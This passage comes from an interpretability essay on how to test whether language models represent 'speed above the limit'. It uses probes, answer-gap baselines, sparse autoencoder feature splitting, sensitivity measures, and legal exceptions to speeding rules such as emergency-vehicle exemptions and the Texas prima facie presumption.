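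Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output, but the cutoff was badly placed. Moving the cutoff from zero to a value fitted on other arguments raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to about the same level, mainly by centring the gap near zero. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the gap's.

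When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations:

| Probe | Answer gap | Explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The model uses the wrong cutoff | A new cutoff or worked examples |
| Accurate | Near chance | The information doesn't reach the output | Access to the activations |
| Near chance | Near chance | A linear probe finds no sign of the information | Neither |

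If the answer gap is accurate, a probe's success is not evidence of hidden knowledge. The model could still have an over-the-limit feature, because something inside it must produce the gap.

The answer format can also affect the result. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, the gap in Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options, so it ranked almost every case backwards. Qwen3-8B gave neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of 1,200 free replies. Researchers should therefore record the gap and the written answer separately, and test several pairs of answer words.

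Two of their controls apply directly to speeding. Without the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, so much of the signal came from the conclusion's wording. When the false conclusion used the same words in different roles, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59. The equivalent for speeding is to remove the limit from the prompt or replace it with one from another case. If the probe still gives the original answer, that answer doesn't depend on comparing the speed with the limit.

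In another task, the model had to judge whether a series of moves ended at a stated point. Every true end point also served as a false answer for a different series, and a probe given only the stated point had an AUC of exactly 0.50. This balance is possible because the task depends on whether two things are equal. Speeding depends on which number is larger, so when the limit is the largest number in the set, the limit alone is enough to tell that the car isn't speeding.

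When the models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier that used ten visible properties of the text, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probes. A study of free-form journey plans should therefore include a similar classifier as a further baseline, along with a word-based classifier like the one that almost matched Zhang and Ashley's probes for legal factors.

### Above the number but within the law

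In most prompts, a driver who exceeds the limit is also breaking the law, so a feature for v > L would be hard to tell apart from one for unlawful driving. Prompts that involve exceptions in speeding law can distinguish the two.

Section 87 of Britain's *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* exempts a vehicle from speed limits when it is being used for fire, ambulance or police purposes and keeping to the limit would be likely to hinder that use. The same vehicle can therefore be exempt on one trip and not on another.

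Texas treats the limit itself differently. Nobody there may drive faster than is reasonable and prudent in the conditions. A speed above the limit is prima facie evidence of breaking that rule. It therefore counts as unlawful unless the driver proves that it was reasonable, as the state's transport department, TxDOT, explains on its page *Prima Facie Concept*. A speed below the limit can also be unlawful if a special hazard requires a lower one.

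| Case | Above the number? | Unlawful under the speed rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: a car doing 62 in a 50 zone | Yes | Yes |
| Britain: an ambulance doing 62 in a 50 zone, which the limit would delay on its way to a patient | Yes | No |
| Britain: the same ambulance on a trip that the limit would not hinder | Yes | Yes |
| Texas: a car doing 74 where the limit is 70, with no other facts | Yes | Presumed so |
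| Texas: the same car, after the driver proves that 74 was reasonable | Yes | No |
| Texas: a car doing 65 where the limit is 70, in fog that makes 65 unsafe | No | Yes |

The activation of a feature for v > L should match the middle column, and that of a feature for unlawful driving should match the last column. The two ambulance cases are especially useful because they have the same vehicle, speed and limit. If a feature's activation differs between them, the feature responds to more than the speed and the limit.

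The Texas presumption provides a harder test. After the model reads that a car is doing 74 where the limit is 70, a feature for unlawful driving should be active. If the model then reads that a court accepted the speed as reasonable, that feature should become inactive, while the feature for v > L should stay active.

Patching can show whether the model uses the two features in sequence. If it does, switching off the feature for v > L should make the model answer that the ordinary car is neither above 50 nor breaking the law. For the ambulance on an urgent trip, only the answer about whether its speed is above 50 should change, because the ambulance was already driving lawfully.

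Whether a driver is exempt can also depend on the place and date. Texas exempts a physician responding to an emergency call. The British exemption covers other vehicles responding to an emergency at the request of an NHS ambulance service, so a doctor called directly by a patient's family might not qualify. A replacement for section 87 in the *Road Safety Act 2006* would restrict the exemption to drivers who have completed, or are taking, a course in high-speed driving. The replacement had not come into force by August 2026, so a model that treated it as current law would reach the wrong verdict about an untrained ambulance driver, even if it compared the speed and the limit correctly.

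### One margin split into several features

A sparse autoencoder may contain no single feature for v > L even if the model represents the margin clearly. Several features could each cover a limited range of margins, as ten features do for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, produced this kind of division by training autoencoders on points around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, the autoencoder divided the circle into arcs, and more features gave slightly better results. This did not happen when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. In a simulation of the unfavourable case, an autoencoder with 100 million features used so many on one common curve that it found only 3 million of the features in the data. A rare feature, like one for speeding, could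 be among those it missed. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real autoencoders.

Bhalla and colleagues found a similar division of years in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of their autoencoders had some features for the last digit, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. In the following invented example, three features cover different ranges of the margin. The test has 30 speeding cases, from 1 to 30 mph over the limit, and 30 lawful ones, from at the limit to 29 mph under. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that occur on speeding cases, recall is the share of speeding cases it catches, and F1 combines the two.

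| Feature is active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 under to 8 over | 67% | 27% | 38% |
| From 5 to 18 over | 100% | 47% | 64% |
| From 15 to 40 over | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Any of the three | 88% | 100% | 94% |

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores features with these measures, counting a feature as active whenever its value is above zero. In this example, a researcher who looked only for the best single feature would conclude that the model misses almost half of speeding drivers. Together, the three features are active for every speeding driver, but they also give false alarms just below the limit, because nothing in the autoencoder's training makes a feature's range start at a margin of zero.

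To find such a group, the researcher can look for features that are often active together or that take over from one another as the speed rises. Bhalla and colleagues found that these activity patterns identified related features much better than similarity between the features' directions did. They also warn that changing one feature in a group can push the activations off the curve. The patching test should therefore change the whole group.

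### Measuring missed activations

Researchers usually identify a feature from the text that activates it, which doesn't show them the similar text it misses. To measure these misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples that activate a feature and asked for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower. Human judges found 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so poor generated texts did not explain the low sensitivity.

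This method would not be enough for a speed limit. If a feature activates only at 15 mph or more over the limit, its examples will all involve large margins, and so will the new texts. The feature could then have perfect sensitivity while missing every driver who is 5 mph over. The test cases have to come from the legal rule, with equal numbers at each margin.

When the main feature misses a case, the researcher should check whether a narrower feature covers it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature for words that start with S catches seven out of ten such words, and narrower features catch the other three. Grouping the narrower features with the main one would recover the missing cases.

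Other misses come from the autoencoder's selection rule. TopK autoencoders, a common type, keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the sensitivity of features in GPT-2, or how reliably they stayed active when the wording changed but the meaning did not. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497. These features often scored just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording could remove them. In one autoencoder, the features nearest the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

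The best autoencoder settings for this search are unclear. Tian and colleagues found that autoencoders with more active features per token had higher average sensitivity, and that sensitivity fell as the total number of features grew. Huang and colleagues found that the total number made little difference. The two studies used different autoencoders and different kinds of new text, so a speeding study should try several settings. It should also record each feature's score before the selection step, which would show whether an inactive feature had responded to the speeding driver but narrowly missed the cutoff.

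### What would rule the feature out

If the model answers speeding questions wrongly and neither a probe nor the answer gap beats the single-number baselines, the model probably doesn't compare the speed with the limit, and the search for the feature can stop.

If the model answers correctly, its activations must contain at least one signal that tracks whether v > L, because the answer gap is itself a weighted sum of the final vector's entries. So the experiment can only rule out a more general feature, one that exists before the model chooses its answer and works for every limit and wording. Reversing the question is one way to test for such a feature, because the answer gap should change sign but the feature should not.

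For the other test, the researcher trains a separate probe for each limit, using speeds on both sides of it, and tests each probe on the other limits without moving the cutoff. A probe trained only at 50 could succeed there by detecting speeds above 50, so a failure at 30 or 70 is not by itself evidence against a general feature. The evidence is strong if probes trained on many limits at once also fail on new ones, and patches that switch the answer at one limit have no effect at another. The model would then seem to have separate signals for particular limits, like entries in a lookup table.
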